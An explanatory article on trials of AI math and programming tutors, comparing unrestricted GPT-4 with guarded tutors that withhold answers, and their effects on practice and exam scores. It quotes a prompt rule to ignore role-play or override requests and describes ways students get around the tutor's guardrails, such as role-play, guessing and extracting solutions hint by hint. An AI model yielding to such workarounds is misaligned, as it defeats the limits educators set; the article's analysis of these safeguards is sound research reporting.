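Bastani and colleagues print both prompts for a practice problem from the first eleventh-grade session. Students had to find the equation of the line through A(−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

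Parallel lines have the same slope, so we first find the slope of the given line. Rearranging its equation gives y = (2/3)x + 5/3, so the slope is 2/3. The line through A with that slope is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2). Multiplying by 3 and collecting terms gives the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

GPT Base's prompt was only a few sentences long. The researchers asked GPT-4 to tutor a student through the process of solving the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully. Typing "what is the answer?" counted as an instruction, and GPT Base would usually reply with the full solution, so in practice students decided whether it tutored them or did the problem for them.

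GPT Tutor would usually reply to the same request by asking students what they were stuck on. The researchers illustrate this with a made-up conversation but do not report how often GPT Tutor gave a solution away despite its rules.

GPT Tutor's prompt was much longer, and each practice problem had its own version. It combined general rules about how to help with notes on the particular problem. The prompt for the line problem wrongly describes the student as learning about conditional propositions, a topic in logic. That description was probably left over from a ninth-grade session.

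### Instructions against reliance

The researchers told GPT-4 to ask for the student's work so far and to give no help until the student had provided it, so that students would try the problem first. If the student had made a mistake, GPT-4 was to explain why the step was wrong and then give a clarification or a hint.

GPT-4 was also instructed to give as little information as possible at first, and more only if the student still struggled. On the line problem, a student who had not started would first get a question about the slopes of parallel lines, and would still have to find the slope, write the equation and simplify it.

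GPT-4 had two further rules for students who simply wanted the solution. It was never to give the full solution, and it was to ignore requests to role-play or override its instructions. Without the second rule, a student might have got around the first by asking GPT-4 to play a teacher reading out the answer key.

### Solutions and notes against errors

GPT Base had to solve each problem itself and got about half of them wrong. For GPT Tutor, the researchers put one or more correct solutions in the prompt. The prompt for the line problem gives the four steps and two forms of the final equation, so that GPT-4 would not reject a correct answer written differently.

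The prompt also listed common mistakes and how to respond to them. For example, a student might say that the slope of 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 is 2 because they took the number in front of x without rearranging the equation. GPT-4 was supposed to warn the student that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

Other students might notice that every line parallel to this one can be written as 2x − 3y + c = 0. GPT-4 was supposed to tell them they were right but still had to find c. Putting in the coordinates of A gives −4 − 9 + c = 0, so c is 13.

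A former teacher at the school helped Kabakcı, the teacher among the co-authors, with these materials. The materials followed the national syllabus and drew on the school's own books. The teachers supplied the problems, solutions and common mistakes, and the other researchers inserted them into a template.

These notes may have reduced reliance as well as errors, because they let GPT-4 give a hint about the step where students usually go wrong instead of explaining the whole method.

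### Why the results do not show which guardrail mattered

The exam loss nearly disappeared with GPT Tutor. In the pre-registered comparison of the two tools, GPT Tutor students scored 0.028 higher on the exam than GPT Base students, with a plausible range of 0.005 to 0.052. This simple test probably makes the range too narrow, but the result is direct evidence that the guardrails together reduced the harm.

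The researchers did not test the two guardrails separately, which would have taken at least two more tools. One would have given the teachers' solutions to any student who asked. If students using it had still done worse on the exam, the tool's errors could not have been the cause. The other would have withheld solutions but had no correct ones to work from, so its hints might have led students towards wrong answers.

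Bastani and her colleagues' regression on GPT-4's error rates suggests that a tool with the correct solutions but no rules against giving answers would have raised practice scores about as much as GPT Tutor did. The supplied solutions may therefore explain most of GPT Tutor's advantage in practice. The regression's forecast for the exam is too uncertain to show whether such a tool would have matched GPT Tutor there, and the rules against giving answers may have done more to protect exam scores.

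GPT Tutor students did well during practice but no better than the Control group on the exam. The estimate is precise enough that an average exam gain of more than about two marks in 100 is unlikely.

Some students may have benefited from GPT Tutor despite the average result. Students who studied for more hours than the median scored slightly higher on the exam if they had practiced with GPT Tutor than if they had practiced without AI, while the others scored slightly lower. The difference between the two effects was 0.043, with a standard error of 0.023, so it could be due to chance.

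### How students could still avoid the work

GPT Tutor had to say whether a student's answer was correct, which was a weakness because students could find some answers by guessing. Few would guess 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, but the first practice problem in ninth grade asked whether a logical statement was true or false, so a single guess was enough. If a student gave a correct answer without help, GPT-4 was instructed to confirm it before asking for an explanation, so the student could write the answer down and move on without explaining it. Many students began by offering an answer, but their messages do not show how many were guessing.

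Students could also get a solution one step at a time, since the rules allowed a hint to include the next step. The line problem has only four steps, so a student who kept asking for hints might need to do little more than the final simplification.

A chat log from a later project by Hamsa and Osbert Bastani shows how this can happen. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues describe a student who had to write code to check whether a number is odd. The student claimed to have no idea how to start, and the tutor suggested using the remainder. The student then asked whether an "if" statement was needed, and the tutor confirmed that it was. When the student asked for the answer, the tutor refused and asked what they had tried, but by then it had already supplied one of the two main ideas in the solution and confirmed the other.

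### Whether guarded tutors teach more than no AI

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), led by Patrick Bassner, ran a trial with the same three conditions as the Turkish study. Students in an introductory programming course had 90 minutes to write a program that adds up numbers by splitting the work between threads, parts of a program that run at the same time. One group used Iris, an AI tutor that gives hints but withholds full solutions. Another used ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had only traditional web resources.

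According to TUM's *Study Results*, the ChatGPT group scored 72% on the exercise, the Iris group 58% and the group without AI 30%. All three groups knew more about the topic afterwards, but they did not differ significantly on the knowledge test or in how well they understood code. Iris, which withheld solutions, therefore led to lower exercise scores than ChatGPT without a detectable gain in learning.

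The trial also found no detectable harm from unrestricted ChatGPT, so there may have been nothing for Iris's guardrails to prevent. But with only about 90 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a loss as small as the Turkish one, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers removed 177 of the 452 participants after quality checks, which could have made the groups less comparable.

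TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) overstates these results. It describes ChatGPT as a "comfort trap" that hides weaker engagement and less learning, although the learning tests showed no significant difference. It also claims that only Iris raised motivation. Iris students did report significantly more intrinsic motivation than students without AI, and ChatGPT students did not, but the difference between Iris and ChatGPT students was not significant.

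A guarded tutor also has little effect if students rarely use it. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) discusses a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education organisation Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. The median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what students gain from Khan Academy's exercises without generative AI.

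### What a tutor can do besides withholding answers

GPT Tutor was an early attempt that relied on prompting, with no special training of the model. Sungu told Tech & Learning that better prompts and other improvements could eventually enable such a tutor to help students learn. Later studies have tested some possible improvements.

Asher and colleagues tested a tutor that gave feedback after every mistake instead of waiting for a question. They recruited 400 adults online who could not yet write an equation for the amount of fencing around a field. Participants tried three practice problems and got one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt. Some saw only the correct equation, some also got a standard explanation, and some got that explanation plus an AI-written comment on their own mistake. The rest worked with a Socratic tutor, which asks questions that lead the learner to the answer.

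In one problem, a rectangular yard has 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant answered correctly. When it asked about the gate, the participant removed a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant corrected the equation.

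The tutor led participants to the right equation after 64% of their errors. On harder versions of the practised problems, they later scored 9 percentage points higher than the average of the two groups that got explanations, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The difference was smaller against the standard explanation alone, at 54% compared with 48%. They did no better on two problems that went beyond what they had practised.

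Participants in every group of this experiment had to try each problem before they got any feedback, whereas GPT Base students could ask for the answer before trying anything. The experiment therefore tests whether withholding the answer after a failed attempt helps, and suggests that it can if the tutor guides the learner to correct the mistake.

However, besides withholding solutions, the Socratic tutor let people try again, broke the problem into smaller questions and encouraged them. Its users practiced for about 13 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other groups. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that the other groups might have learned as much if they had spent the extra time on more practice problems.

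Unlike GPT Tutor, the Socratic tutor also gave and explained the answer if a participant had not found the equation after six replies. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a limit like this may be useful. The study analysed 1,260 conversations between university students and a chemistry tutor that was never to solve the problem for them. The longer students stayed stuck, the less likely they were to recover on their next turn, and the less further questions seemed to help.

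When one of the tutor's planned questions failed, students recovered on the next turn 28% of the time if the tutor repeated the question and 40% of the time if it addressed their error. The researchers did not randomise these replies, so the two groups of students may have differed. They also replayed 150 such moments through a model whose only restriction was not to give direct answers, and it responded with another question every time. GPT Tutor's rules also required it to give more information if a student still struggled, and the teachers' notes on common mistakes gave GPT-4 specific material for its replies.

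Hamsa and Osbert Bastani's next design changed which problems students practised. Hamsa Bastani explained in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that it was meant to keep students struggling with the material by giving each of them problems of suitable difficulty.

The researchers tested this in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei in 2025, and analysed the results of 770 students. Everyone had the same AI tutor, which avoided giving answers unless a student had shown substantial effort. Students had to solve each problem before moving on and could not copy and paste. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed series of problems, from easy to hard, and let an algorithm choose the problems for the other half.

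The algorithm estimates how much a student knows, how fast they learn and how far they are likely to get in the current module. After each problem, it updates these estimates using the number of serious attempts the student made and the quality of their conversation with the tutor. It then simulates many possible sequences of future problems, picks the one that should lead to the most learning and assigns its first problem. A student who solves a problem only after asking for the answer several times can therefore get a different next problem from one who solved it alone.

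Students given the adaptive series scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written final exam without AI. Angel Chung, who led the study, and colleagues equate this to as much as six to nine months of schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The students had volunteered for the course. Those new to Python gained more than those with experience.

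Students with the adaptive series also practised for about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the others. The researchers think this greater engagement explains the gain. If so, some of the gain may come just from more practice, though getting students to practise longer is itself useful.

This experiment shows that students using a guarded tutor can learn more when the choice of practice problems improves, even if the rules about giving answers stay the same. It does not test the effect of withholding answers, because the tutor withheld them from all students. The experiment also had no group without AI. As Contractor and Reyes point out, it compares two versions of the same tutor, so it does not show whether either was better than ordinary study.
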